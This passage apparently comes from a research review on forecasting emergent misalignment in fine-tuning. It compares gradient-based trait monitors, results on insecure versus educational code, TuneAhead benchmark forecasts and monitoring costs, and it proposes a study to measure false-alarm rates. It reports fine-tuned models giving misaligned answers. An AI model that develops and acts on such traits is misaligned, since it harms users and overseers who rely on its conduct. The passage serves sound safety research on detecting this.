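Most of the correlation also reflects which questions' margins move easily. If the margin rises by 60 nats on one question and 20 on another regardless of the training data, a forecast can rank the questions correctly without distinguishing harmful data from harmless data. This is roughly what happened, since the forecasts for insecure and educational code had a correlation of 0.99, and the forecast for one predicted the other's results nearly as well as its own.

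The size of R is misleading for comparing different kinds of data, because an alarm based on it would rate harmless chat as more dangerous than insecure code. Ordinary, well-behaved chat data had a higher average cosine with the margin gradient (0.024) than insecure code did (0.019), and insecure code with its answers shuffled between prompts had the highest (0.032).

Nadaf found a small effect of intent. On 69% of the question groups, R was higher for insecure code than for the educational version, by about 7% of their shared level. But the models' answers after training showed the reverse of what this forecast implied. The insecure-code models gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational models gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

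R also can't forecast what changes with the learning rate. The direction u is the same at every rate, so raising η only scales the predicted change. The calculation leaves out the curvature and noise that make high-rate runs turn out differently.

### Forecasting a benchmark score

Forecasts of ordinary task performance have had a more convincing test. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) train for 100 steps and record ten features of this short run, such as how fast the loss falls and how much the gradients vary. A set of decision trees uses these and 14 features of the data set, including its size and repetitiveness, to predict the score the full run would reach.

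The experiment included more than 1,300 LoRA training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with varied data and training settings. On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of the predicted MMLU scores were within three points of the true score. In an illustrative set of ten candidate runs, six of them failures, skipping the predicted failures saved 37% of the computing time.

The method works with a target the developer has chosen in advance and measured in hundreds of earlier runs. A developer rarely has hundreds of examples of an unwanted trait, and a benchmark score usually changes more smoothly than a misalignment rate with a threshold. Still, testing the method on hundreds of unseen runs with varied settings is a better example for safety monitoring to follow than finding a correlation within a few runs.

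### What monitoring costs

The trait monitor is cheap to run but expensive to set up. The table gives the main costs for one model.

| Method | Setup | Each use |
|---|---|---|
| Trait monitor | 12 calibration runs with 11,232 answers and 22,464 gradings | 115 prompts per checkpoint, with no answers to generate |
| Behavioural test | a set of questions | 72 answers and 144 gradings per checkpoint |
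| First-step forecast | 195 questions, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer | gradients for 64 training examples and 195 answer pairs |
| TuneAhead | over 900 finished runs | 100 training steps and an analysis of the data set |

The calibration figures come from testing 156 checkpoints on 72 questions each and grading each answer once for alignment and once for coherence. Setting up the monitor therefore costs as much as training 12 runs and testing the behaviour of every checkpoint in them. It saves money only after it has replaced the behavioural tests for more than 12 runs, and each recalibration for a new model or training method restarts the count.

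That trade-off is worthwhile for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and trains the same model thousands of times. A laboratory with one large and unusual run would probably find it cheaper and more reliable to test behaviour directly. The monitor also saves less if alarms are frequent, since each one should trigger a behavioural test.

### A decisive test

None of these results shows whether an early checkpoint can reveal what a run on ordinary, mixed data will end up teaching. Nghiem and colleagues used narrow data sets and almost always the same LoRA learning rate, and they predicted current behaviour. A study could settle the question along these lines:

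1. Build 20 pairs of broad data sets that mix chat, code and maths. Both members of a pair have the same prompts, but in one of them between 1% and 100% of the answers teach an unwanted trait.
2. Train on each data set at three learning rates, which gives 60 harmful and 60 harmless runs. Save checkpoints at equal values of ηt, including several in the first ten steps.
3. At 1%, 5% and 10% of the total ηt, register a forecast of the final behaviour from each method before the run continues.
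4. Test the finished models and score the forecasts without changing any threshold.

The harmless runs are needed to estimate the false-alarm rate. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 test runs that stayed safe, but even if those runs were fully independent, the true rate could be as high as 22%. With no false alarms in 60 independent runs, the upper limit would fall to about 5%. Runs on the same data at different learning rates aren't fully independent, so the real limit would be somewhat higher.

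Random guessing would identify the harmful run in about half of the pairs, and it would get at least 40 of 60 pairs right less than 1% of the time. A developer with only one run has no matching harmless run to compare it with, so the study should also score alarms whose thresholds are fixed in advance.

Each method needs to do better than simply testing the early checkpoint's behaviour with the same amount of compute. Shift size, training loss and logit amplification would also be useful comparisons. Some of the unwanted traits should be outside the seven that the monitor measures, such as a preference for one brand. For these, people or AI agents who don't know the training data could use the open-ended methods and write down what they think the run is teaching.

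The final tests also need enough independent answers, or noise will hide a good forecast. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same question don't count as independent, so the usual eight-question test is far too small. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect changes of about 3 points in a model that gave aligned answers about 95% of the time, and of 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models.

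Kaplan also sampled every model twice to check that the difference between the two samples was near zero, and reported how large a change each negative result could have missed. The proposed study should do the same, and should test reasoning models with reasoning both on and off. Its 120 runs would not be many more than the 84 that Nghiem and colleagues trained for their main experiment, though broad data would need more examples per run.
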